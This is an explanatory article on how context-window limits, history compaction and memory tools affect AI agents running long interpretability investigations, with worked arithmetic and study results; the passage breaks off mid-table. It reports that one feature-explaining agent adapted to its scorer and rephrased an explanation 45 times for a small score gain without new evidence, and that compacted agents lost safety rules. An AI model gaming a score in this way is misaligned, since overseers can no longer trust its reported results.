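# Context limits and external memory in long automated interpretability investigations

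## What is an automated interpretability investigation, and why does it outgrow a context window?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which components inside a trained neural network respond to which inputs, and how those components together produce an output. A researcher guesses what a component does, feeds the network text that should confirm or refute the guess, measures the response, and revises the guess. In an automated interpretability investigation, an AI agent does this work instead of a researcher.

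An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool to call, reads the result and decides what to do next. It studies a target model, which is usually older and smaller than the agent. The harness is the ordinary software around the agent. It runs the tools, stores the files and assembles the text that the agent reads at each step.

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at one time. Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, describes tokens as the smallest building blocks a model processes, such as part of a word or of an image. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, by the estimate in AI Toolbox's *gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026). A long investigation can produce several times as many tokens as the context window holds.

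### Two small investigations

Current language models pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head gives a weight to each earlier token and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. These weights are the head's attention pattern. Other components, called MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. A circuit is a subnetwork of heads and MLPs that together carry out one task.

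In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 work out the function of each component in circuits that human researchers had already mapped. One component was attention head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The agent studied what this head does on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

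The harness started the run with readings from ten such sentences. At the final "to", the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 on "Ryan" when Kenneth was the giver. A second tool, the logit lens, converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token. It showed that the head strongly promoted the name it attended to. The agent used these results to write five hypotheses. One was that the head finds the recipient of a gift, and another was that it just follows a positional rule that favours names early in the sentence. The agent then designed experiments to tell the hypotheses apart by using verbs other than giving ("Sarah talked to"), reversing the order of the two names, and adding a third person to the scene.

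The agent also used activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the target model's prediction changes. If the correct answer becomes less likely, the component was helping to produce it. Disabling head 9.9 lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent concluded that the head picks out the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name after "to", but does not do this for companies or planets.

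The run illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence of discovery because Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite this circuit from memory, including the published label for this head ("name mover").

Other investigations start from a concept and look for the place where the target model represents it. The model's internal state at each token is a long vector of numbers, its activations, and single entries of that vector seldom match anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It turns a state h into feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state as

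ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f

where d_f is the direction that belongs to feature f and b is a constant. An SAE feature is one of these directions. Many of them match a recognisable pattern in text, such as Python code. Steering adds a feature's direction to the state while the model is writing, h ← h + α d_f, where α sets the strength. A well-known case appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge forced on, the model mentions the bridge in every response.

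*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the one feature that best represents a given concept, out of 131,072 in a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature that reached an activation of 32.92 on sentences about real cats. The agent then tested it on texts that contained the letters "cat" but were not about the animal. The feature reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the string "cat", and the agent chose a different feature.

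### What fills the window

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights do not change while it is in use, and each call begins with only the text that the harness sends. For the agent to use at step ten what it found at step three, the harness must send that finding again. The simplest approach is to append every tool call, result and piece of reasoning to a running history and send the full history with each call. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach as the baseline in its study of general-purpose agents. Providers charge less for text they have already processed by storing the computation. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million stored tokens and $5 per million new ones, but stored tokens take up just as much of the context window.

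Interpretability tools lengthen this history quickly because a measurement on a neural network rarely returns just one number. In the toolkit that Haklay and colleagues built, the logit lens returns the 20 most probable tokens by default for each prompt and head, so a call that covers 20 prompts for one head returns 400 tokens with their probabilities. The patching tool returns ten tokens for each pair of prompts. The search tool of Tan and colleagues accepts up to 64 texts per request and returns feature activations with their ranks in the full dictionary. An agent that asks for the ten strongest features on each of 64 texts gets 640 entries, or about 7,700 tokens at a dozen tokens per entry.

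Each hypothesis also needs its own test material. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents start from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. For every hypothesis, they write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, score the results on seven metrics, then revise the hypotheses and test again. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando split discovery and explanation between two agents partly because, they write, a single agent would have to fit all the discovery evidence into one window, and its explanations would get worse as the context grew.

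The amount of data grows further when the object of study is a long text, such as the transcript of another model's conversation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out that a standard SAE works token by token, so the number of active features grows in proportion to the transcript's length. They propose an SAE that describes a whole conversational turn with a fixed number of features, which reduces the data before an agent reads it.

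Code and its output also fill the context window. *You and Your Research Agent*, an October 2025 post by Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, describes setup code that takes up many tokens and is slow to run, and scripts that run for minutes only to fail on a trivial error just after the model has loaded. Goodfire gives its agents a live notebook, in which they can repair and rerun a single cell, but the text, error messages and images it returns all enter the history. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6 und Sonnet* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use more than 100,000 tokens just searching logs, databases and source code. This is a testimonial on a vendor's page about a different kind of work, so it supports at most the order of magnitude.

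### The arithmetic of context growth

If the harness keeps everything, the length of the history after n tool calls is

L = s + n(t + r)

where s is the length of the fixed instructions, t the mean length of a tool's output and r the mean length of the agent's own reasoning per call. Suppose that s is 10,000 tokens, t is 8,000 and r is 1,000. These values are assumptions for the sake of illustration; no study has measured them for interpretability agents as a class. A window of 200,000 tokens then fills after about 21 calls and a window of a million after about 110.

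Whether that is enough depends on the question. Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, over 4.5 rounds of hypothesis and experiment. At the assumed rate, 14 calls produce a history of 136,000 tokens, which fits even the smaller window. Tan and colleagues recorded averages of about 5 to 21 search requests per concept, depending on the model. These fit too, though the highest average barely does. On these figures, a question about one head or one feature does not outgrow a context window.

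The trouble comes from multiplication. The largest circuit in the study by Haklay and colleagues, which lets the model LLaMA-7B keep track of which object is in which box, has 64 attention heads. At 14 calls each, a full account of it takes about 900 calls and 8 million tokens. (Haklay and colleagues never faced that sum in one window, since they analysed each component in a separate run.) Because the result rests on an assumed t, it helps to see how far it moves when t changes:

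| Mean tool output (t) | Calls that fill 200,000 tokens | Calls that fill 1,000,000 tokens | History for a 64-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 63 | 330 | 2.7 million tokens |
| 8,000 tokens | 21 | 110 | 8.1 million tokens |
| 20,000 tokens | 9 | 47 | 18.8 million tokens |

Even with the shortest outputs in the table, investigating the circuit would use nearly three times as many tokens as a million-token window holds. For the investigation to fit, each call and its reasoning would have to use less than about 1,100 tokens, and a single logit-lens reading over 20 prompts would exceed that.

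Resending the history also means that the agent rereads almost all of it several times. Under the middle assumption, an agent that reaches its 110th call has built up a history of one million tokens but has read about 55 million in total.

### Window sizes in late 2026

The million-token window in these calculations is roughly what the leading models offered in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, takes 1,000,000 tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, citing the company's documentation, gives its window as up to one million tokens for input and output combined, and AI Toolbox gives the exact size as 1,048,576. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra*,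 of which at most 922,000 can be input. An agent's history is all input, so the agent in the example above would reach that limit after 101 calls.

Some model families got windows of this size later than others. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens, and its successor Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic dates to 5 February 2026, has one of a million. Omri and colleagues describe a rise from tens of thousands of tokens to over a million within two years, but argue that the records of an agent's tool use "inevitably exceed any fixed context budget". The formula supports this for any investigation that keeps going, because L rises with every call while the window stays fixed. When L reaches the window's limit, the harness has to leave something out. It often does this through compaction, which replaces earlier history with a model-written summary. A context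 boundary is any point at which work continues without the full earlier history in the window.

### Why research depends on its history

How much an agent loses at a context boundary depends on what it can recover from elsewhere. Goodfire argues that this is a bigger problem for research than for software development, which it calls "more Markovian". A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. A programmer can often learn everything needed to add a feature or fix a bug from the current code. A research project often has no single codebase like this. Goodfire says a new experiment should take into account earlier results discussed in a chat thread, ideas that somebody tried long ago and knows to be dead ends, and intuitions from weeks of conversation with collaborators, much of which isn't in any file an agent could open.

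An agent that takes over a half-finished program can run the test suite to find out what works. Goodfire also notes in the same post that research has no such check for whether an experiment is complete or its result correct, so an agent that takes over a half-finished investigation may find a stated conclusion but have no quick way to learn how well supported it is.

Goodfire writes from several months of its own practice and offers no measurements. The contrast is also one of degree, since programmers abandon designs too, and the surviving code does not explain why. Goodfire's examples concern knowledge that people had but the agent never received. By contrast, an agent working alone has a word-for-word record of its own dead ends in its history until the first context boundary. After that, they survive only if something carried them over. In the search for the "cat" feature, Claude Opus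 5 had to submit a single feature number, which does not record the rejected candidate or the "Copycat killer" test that ruled it out. An agent that resumed the search with only that number might test the same candidate again, or even choose it if its test sentences were less thorough.

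## Do agents lose findings that are still in their context window?

Before the first context boundary, an agent's history still contains every measurement from the run, but its final answer can ignore some of them. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent didn't use a missing finding or the harness had cut or summarised it away. Telling these apart requires reading the exact text that the model received on its last call. If the finding is in that text, the agent did not use it.

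A larger context window helps with findings that no longer fit, but not with findings that the agent loses while they are still in the window. It could make those losses more likely by surrounding the findings with more text.

### An agent that overlooked its own findings

The most direct evidence from interpretability comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an agent that explains SAE features. They built it in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentored research programme on AI alignment.

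Parkhamchuk and Payne started with Delphi, a software library that labels features in a single step. It gives a language model texts on which a feature is active and prompts it to describe the pattern. They checked Delphi's labels for 50 features by hand and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input text when the feature was about predicting the next token. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too wordy.

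A model that sees only the strongest examples is unlikely to avoid most of these errors, so the agent had tools for collecting other evidence. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and studied features from layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. It could fetch texts that activated a feature at any strength or not at all, look up which tokens the feature promotes, steer the target model with the feature, and score a draft explanation.

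Parkhamchuk and Payne judged verify_hypothesis to be the most useful tool. It tests an explanation on new sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and edge cases meant to disprove the explanation. One feature looked like it might respond to the word "video". The agent tried sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

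A run repeated this cycle of evidence, hypothesis, test and revision, and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. By comparison, EleutherAI, the organisation behind Delphi, estimates that one-shot labels for 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about half a cent each.

Parkhamchuk and Payne report that in long runs (60,000 to 350,000 tokens), the agent made valuable observations and then left them out of its final explanation. The most recent findings displaced earlier ones. In several runs the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. On feature 7, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row for a 2% gain in score without running another experiment.

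Poor memory does not explain all of this. An agent with perfect recall could also have spent 45 attempts on wording if it was optimizing only for the score. When a correct explanation gets worse, the agent may have lost track of the evidence behind the first version, or it may have sacrificed accuracy for a higher score. Parkhamchuk and Payne also saw the agent keep bad hypotheses when it should have started over, which a preference for recent findings does not easily explain.

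Refining an explanation does not necessarily make it worse. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes a similar agent that refines its explanations through targeted experiments, and according to the paper's subtitle, agents can explain complex features this way. The 45 rephrasings on feature 7, however, added no new evidence that could have corrected the explanation.

### Saving insights and recalling them

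Parkhamchuk and Payne responded by adding two more tools. The agent uses remember_insight to save observations during the investigation and recall_insights to retrieve them before it writes the final explanation.

If the history still fits in the context window, recalling an insight gives the agent no new information. The tool puts a short copy of the observation at the end of the history, right before the agent writes its answer. Notes that carry findings across a context boundary serve a different purpose, even if the tool looks the same, because they give the agent information that is no longer in its window.

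Parkhamchuk and Payne report that recalling the findings before finalising "consistently improved the output". They give no figure for the improvement, and their post doesn't compare otherwise identical runs with and without the two tools, so the claim is an observation by the people who built the agent. Even if it is right, the cause is unclear. Moving the observations to the end of the context may have helped, but so may saving them, because the agent has to decide at the time of the measurement that a result matters and put it into a sentence. Runs in which the agent saves insights but never recalls them would help separate these explanations.

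It is also unclear whether the early findings were still in the window. Parkhamchuk and Payne do not say what their token counts include. Claude Opus 4.5, a bigger model of the same generation as Haiku 4.5, has a window of 200,000 tokens. If Haiku 4.5's window is no larger, and the 350,000 tokens reported for the longest runs is the length of the history, the harness must have dropped or condensed part of that history, and some early findings were gone.

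The count may instead be the total number of tokens the agent read across all its calls, in which case the history was much shorter. A run of 50 calls that totaled 350,000 tokens would average only 7,000 tokens per call, so the agent would have overlooked findings in a nearly empty window. Runs of 60,000 tokens would have fit in a 200,000-token window under either interpretation, so if findings were buried in those runs, the agent failed to use information it still had in context.

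### Why the agent's scores do not settle the question

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. In the detection test, a language model reads an explanation and predicts which sentences activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it does the same for highlighted tokens within a sentence. The average combines these two scores with a third based on embeddings.

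| Measure | Human researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Given the human results, the table probably doesn't show that the long investigation added nothing, or that the agent forgot what it had learned. A human researcher wrote that feature 1 activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

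Parkhamchuk and Payne trace the difference to weak activations. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples and much noisier. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which the scoring model has trouble applying. An agent that forgets an edge case can therefore score higher than one that includes it in its explanation.

The agent also adapted to the scorer. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.81. It seldom used the steering tool, whose results did not raise the score, although about 15% of the features were of the kind that steering is meant to reveal. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. The 2.2-point gap between the agent and Delphi does not measure how much the agent forgot.

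### Overlooked evidence in short runs

Agents also fail to use evidence when their context is short. In Tan and colleagues' SAE feature searches, Claude Opus 5 averaged about nine tool requests per concept. When it looked for a feature that represents Portuguese text, it wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that had activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). That feature scored 13.9 overall, while the one human experts had chosen scored 95.0. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found a feature that reached 26.33 on its Portuguese sentence and zero on the English translation.

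GLM-5.2, another model in that study, had to find a feature for descriptions of clinical symptoms. Its candidate reached 70.25 on a patient's medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The agent still had this result and discussed it in its report, but wrongly dismissed it as negligible. Claude Sonnet 5 often had the experts' feature in its first search results but did not test it.

Some of the SPAR agent's apparent forgetting may have been misjudgement of this sort. Isolating the effect of context length requires a test that keeps the task fixed and changes only the amount of text around it.

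### Controlled tests of long inputs

Researchers have tested whether language models in general lose information that is still in their context window, but they have not tested this for interpretability agents. The best-known early test is *Lost in the Middle*, which Liu, Lin and colleagues first released in 2023. According to *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026), it found that models did significantly worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input.

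The 2023 result matches the SPAR agent only in part. Findings from the first few calls sit near the start of the history, so the result would imply that the agent loses more findings from the middle of a run. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe early findings competing with recent ones, but do not report where in the history the neglected findings were. The newer tests described below mainly compare context lengths, so they cannot show whether current models still have more trouble using information in the middle.

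*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. In the retrieval task, the model must follow a chain of eight linked items scattered through the input. In the aggregation task, it must find related facts in distant passages and combine them. This task is the closest to writing an explanation from scattered observations. Other tasks test question answering, code understanding and memory of long conversations.

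For each ability, Huang and colleagues average the score over all lengths up to a limit:

A = Σ (ℓ_{i+1} − ℓ_i) · (s_i + s_{i+1}) / 2 ÷ (ℓ_n − ℓ_0)

where s_i is the score at length ℓ_i, and ℓ_0 and ℓ_n are the shortest and longest lengths. Each length is twice the previous one, so with a limit of a million tokens, the step from 512,000 to a million has about half the weight. The following figures combine retrieval, aggregation and multi-step reasoning:

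| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 |

These drops mix the two failures, because the harness removes the middle of any input that is too long for a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score, for example, fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, the first tested length that exceeds its window. At that length, some of the text the model needed may have been missing.

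Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, so little or no text had to be cut to fit, and its losses are better evidence that a model can receive text and not use it. Its overall score fell by 8.5% when the limit rose from 128,000 to a million tokens. This was the smallest decline among the 26 models, and the mean decline was 24.3%. The overall score understates the effect because it includes tests whose length never changes. On the tests that vary in length, Opus 4.6's score fell by 12 to 13%.

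The losses also depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 on retrieval but still scored 98.0 at learning a classification from examples in the input. In general, retrieval and question answering declined the most, and understanding of code declined less for many models. *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of questions about large collections of documents, found a similar decline in an older model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million.

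For runs as long as those of the SPAR agent, shorter inputs are more relevant. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points. Many models also invented more answers about things that did not appear in the documents, and for GLM 4.5 Air the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. An agent with the same weakness might cite a measurement it never made, which would be worse than leaving out a real one.

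Context length matters more when the task is hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder. Weighing several hypotheses against dozens of measurements is probably closer to the hard versions, so a good score on simple retrieval is weak evidence that a model can handle an investigation.

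All these tests give a model one long input and ask for one answer. An agent can repeat a measurement it has lost track of, if it notices the gap. But its history is full of its own abandoned attempts, unlike a collection of documents. *FronTalk* (2026), which tests models on building web pages over several rounds of feedback, is closer to an agent's situation. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did well in the early rounds and much worse in later ones, as the history grew past 100,000 tokens in some dialogues. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped better with the length but still suffered from forgetting, which the study treats as a separate problem.

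On a subset of 12 dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4 did better when it could see less of the history, even with a strict limit of 10,000 tokens. The sample is small, and the model still did worse than when it got the whole task in a single round. If the result holds more widely, old text can make an agent perform worse, and removing some of it could help the agent use the rest.

### A forgotten job

Research agents outside interpretability have shown the same kind of lapse on longer tasks. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 problems in language-model research, such as designing a reward function or filtering training data. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, and some tasks allowed up to 36 hours.

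Each agent could submit its work up to four times and received a score each time, so the scores give a rough idea of how often an agent spoils a good solution. The average drop from best to last submission was small. Claude Sonnet 4's best submissions averaged 24.5 points and its last ones 24.0. The largest gap was GLM-4.5's on data construction, where the best submissions averaged 22.7 and the last ones 15.3. With so few submissions, the scores don't capture any good version that an agent discarded between them. Still, they suggest that not all research agents share the SPAR agent's habit of revising a correct answer into a worse one.

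In one run, the agent started an inference job on one of a machine's GPUs at step 174. At step 229, while that job was still running, the agent started a training job that needed all of the machine's GPUs. The training job crashed because one GPU had less than 1 of its 79 gigabytes of memory free. The agent had not accounted for the inference job.

Wu and colleagues attribute the mistake to "degraded memory and attention", but the launch may no longer have been in the agent's context. In their harness, the agent summarises the earlier half of the history when the history approaches the limit of the window, and 55 steps of code and logs could well have triggered this. If the launch was still in the history at step 229, the agent overlooked it. But if a summary had replaced that part and omitted the running job, the agent could have found the job only by checking what was running on the machine.

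## What is lost when the history is summarised or cleared?

Besides compaction, tool-result clearing and recoverable compression can shorten a history that nears the limit of the context window. Tool-result clearing deletes old tool outputs and leaves everything else in place. Recoverable compression puts a summary in the window, as compaction does, but also saves the original text to disk, where the agent can look it up.

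Whether the history is summarised or cleared affects what the agent can forget. If a summary left out the running GPU job in Wu and colleagues' example, clearing instead would have kept a record of it, because the command that launched the job would have stayed in the context window.

### How compaction works

Most harnesses start compaction when the history reaches a fixed share of the window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) writes this rule as

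ℓ(H) ≥ α · L_max

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L_max is the window's limit and α is the share. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, set α to 0.9 for an agent that does everyday office and study tasks. Anthropic's API uses a token count instead. The default is 150,000, and developers can't set it below 50,000, according to He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a tutorial that Anthropic published for developers.

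The harness then sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarise it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task." The summary should include progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, next steps, and any data needed to continue. Under Anthropic's default prompt, it should include anything helpful, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. Neither prompt mentions failed attempts or the strength of the evidence.

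Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word. Anthropic's compaction summarises everything, including the user's messages and any earlier summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, tested a harness that keeps the initial instructions and the ten most recent events. Anything the summary leaves out is missing from later calls to the model (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The agent can get it back only from outside the history, for example by rereading a file or repeating a measurement.

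### How tool-result clearing works

Clearing is a mechanical edit and needs no model. By default, Anthropic's API starts clearing at 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. The agent's reasoning and all its tool calls, including their arguments, stay in the history. An interpretability agent would still see that it had patched head 9.9 on a certain set of prompts, along with its own comments on the result, but it would lose any numbers it hadn't repeated in those comments.

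To recover lost numbers, the agent repeats the call that produced them. Rereading a file is easy, but repeating a patching run takes computing time again and gives the same numbers only if the agent uses the same prompts and random seed. An agent that works in a live notebook like Goodfire's may only have to print a variable.

Clearing slows the growth of the history without stopping it. If the harness keeps the last M outputs, the length after n calls is

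L = s + n·r + M·t

With the values assumed earlier (s = 10,000, r = 1,000, t = 8,000) and M = 10, a 200,000-token window fills after 110 calls instead of 21, and a million-token window after 910 instead of 110. Investigating the 64-head circuit takes about 900 calls, which would just fit into a million tokens if the placeholders took up no space. But by the end the window would hold the tool outputs from only ten calls, and for the other 890 or so it would hold only the agent's remarks.

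### How recoverable compression works

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, gave an agent two extra tools and let it decide when to use them. When the agent calls manage_context, a model summarises the earlier messages, and the harness saves the originals to disk under an identifier shown with the summary. When the agent calls query_memory with an identifier and a question, another model reads the stored messages and returns the relevant information. The originals stay on disk, but the agent reads another model's account of them.

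In NVIDIA's harness, NOOA, the agent chooses a range of past events and replaces it with a summary it writes itself. It can later fetch the original text of any of those events by number.

### A constructed example

The following patching result is invented, as are all its numbers. Suppose an agent is looking for the part of a target model that recalls which country a landmark is in. It patches head 5 in layer 14 and gets a clear effect. Some time later, the harness compacts the history, and the summary contains these lines:

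"Patching shows that head 14.5 is important for recalling which country a landmark is in. Its effect is far larger than that of other heads. The next step is to find the MLPs that feed it."

This is a reasonable summary, and every sentence in it is true. The table compares it with the original history.

| Detail | Original history | Summary | Question the agent can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
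| Head | Layer 14, head 5 | Layer 14, head 5 | None |
| Prompt set | Landmarks in Europe only | "A landmark" | Does the result hold outside Europe, or is that untested? |
| Sample size | 120 pairs of prompts | Missing | Could the effect be noise? |
| Effect size | Probability of the right country falls by 0.21 | "Important" | Does this head matter more than the next one the agent finds? |
| Control | Ten random heads in layer 14, average fall of 0.02 | "Other heads" | How many heads did the agent compare, and from which layers? |
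| Failed alternative | The head does not simply copy capitalised words: on 40 pairs with people's names, the fall was 0.01 | Missing | Has the agent already ruled out copying? |

A second agent might patch the same head on eight pairs of prompts, measure a fall of 0.05, and compare it with one other head, where the fall is 0.01. A model could summarise this much weaker result in exactly the same words. *KVMem* (2026) makes the general argument that if two different histories have the same summary, a model given only the summary can't recover the difference between them.

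The summary keeps the head's index, so the agent could repeat the experiment and recover most of the numbers. It is less likely to recover the failed alternative, because nothing in the summary would lead it to ask about copying.

Clearing would have left the agent with the arguments of each call, which probably included the head and the prompts. The agent would have kept the effect size, the control and the failed alternative only if it had commented on them at the time.

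### Which details do summaries drop?

The full record in the example is perhaps 150 tokens long, so it fits in a summary, but a long investigation produces hundreds of such records. In He's tutorial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight synthetic review articles about animals used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Compaction replaced a history of roughly 330,000 tokens with a summary of 2,783. At 150 tokens each, a summary of that length would hold 18 patching results and nothing else.

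He checked that summary for six details. It contained all three headline facts, such as the typical lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, but none of the three values from the articles' appendix tables (a heterogeneity statistic, an effect size and a ratio). The test covers only one run, and He picked the items to illustrate this pattern. Even so, interpretability results depend on the kind of evidence that was lost. Developers can replace the default prompt, and He suggests one that asks for every effect size with its source.

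According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to keep broad patterns and first drop exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. A summary may keep the fact that the drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but lose the concentrations that show how much better it works against some than others. For an SAE feature, the exceptions often distinguish a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, as with the "cat" feature that also responded to "Copycat killer".

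Summaries also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that coding agents kept what they needed to finish the task but lost rules about how to work and what to leave alone. Codex lost an average of 2.73 of 3 rules per compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Benchmark scores may not show this loss, because benchmarks mostly check whether the task got done. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar loss in 50 real agent configurations, where a method that shortens text without regard to its type kept only half of the safety constraints.

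In interpretability, such a rule might be to compare every head with random heads, or to save some prompts for a final test. An agent that loses the rule can still write a complete explanation, and readers may not notice that the later results have no control.

The agent is unlikely to notice what it has lost. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that a prose summary erases the record of how the agent reached a conclusion, and that the agent can't detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

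### How often does a summary break a task?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, directly measured how much summarising the history harms an agent's performance. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web-search questions, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They stopped each run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with the files and tools as it had left them.

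On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, it finished 68.5%. When a summary left out information or progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent tended to stop too early. An agent that read "head 14.5 is important" without the sample size could make the same mistake.

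The test is strict because the agent got only as many steps as the successful run had left, so a few repeated searches could make it fail. The agent may also have passed the three attempts at some tasks by luck, and would have failed a fourth even with the full history. The drop from 100% therefore overstates the harm the same summaries would do to an agent with steps to spare.

The comparison between search and coding is more useful, because both kinds of task faced the same limits. The figures are success rates, averaged over the 12 models where a summary was involved:

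| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary and files | Coding, with files only | Coding, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% of steps | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% of steps | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Coding agents did better the later compaction came, because by then much of their work was in the edited files. At the earliest compaction point, the summary didn't help them at all. Search agents did worse the later compaction came, because their evidence existed only in the history and the summary had to preserve more of it.

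An interpretability agent is closer to the search agent. Its tools leave the target model unchanged, and its measurements exist only in the history unless its code or the agent itself saves them to a file. Unlike a search agent, it can usually repeat a measurement exactly if it still has the arguments.

### Are summaries better than plain deletion?

Writing a summary costs money and can introduce errors, so it needs to work better than deleting old outputs to be worthwhile. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, and compared them with keeping the full history. In the deletion condition, called observation masking, the harness replaced every tool output older than ten turns with a placeholder. In the summary condition, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and kept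 the ten most recent turns word for word. An agent could take up to 250 turns. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
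| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

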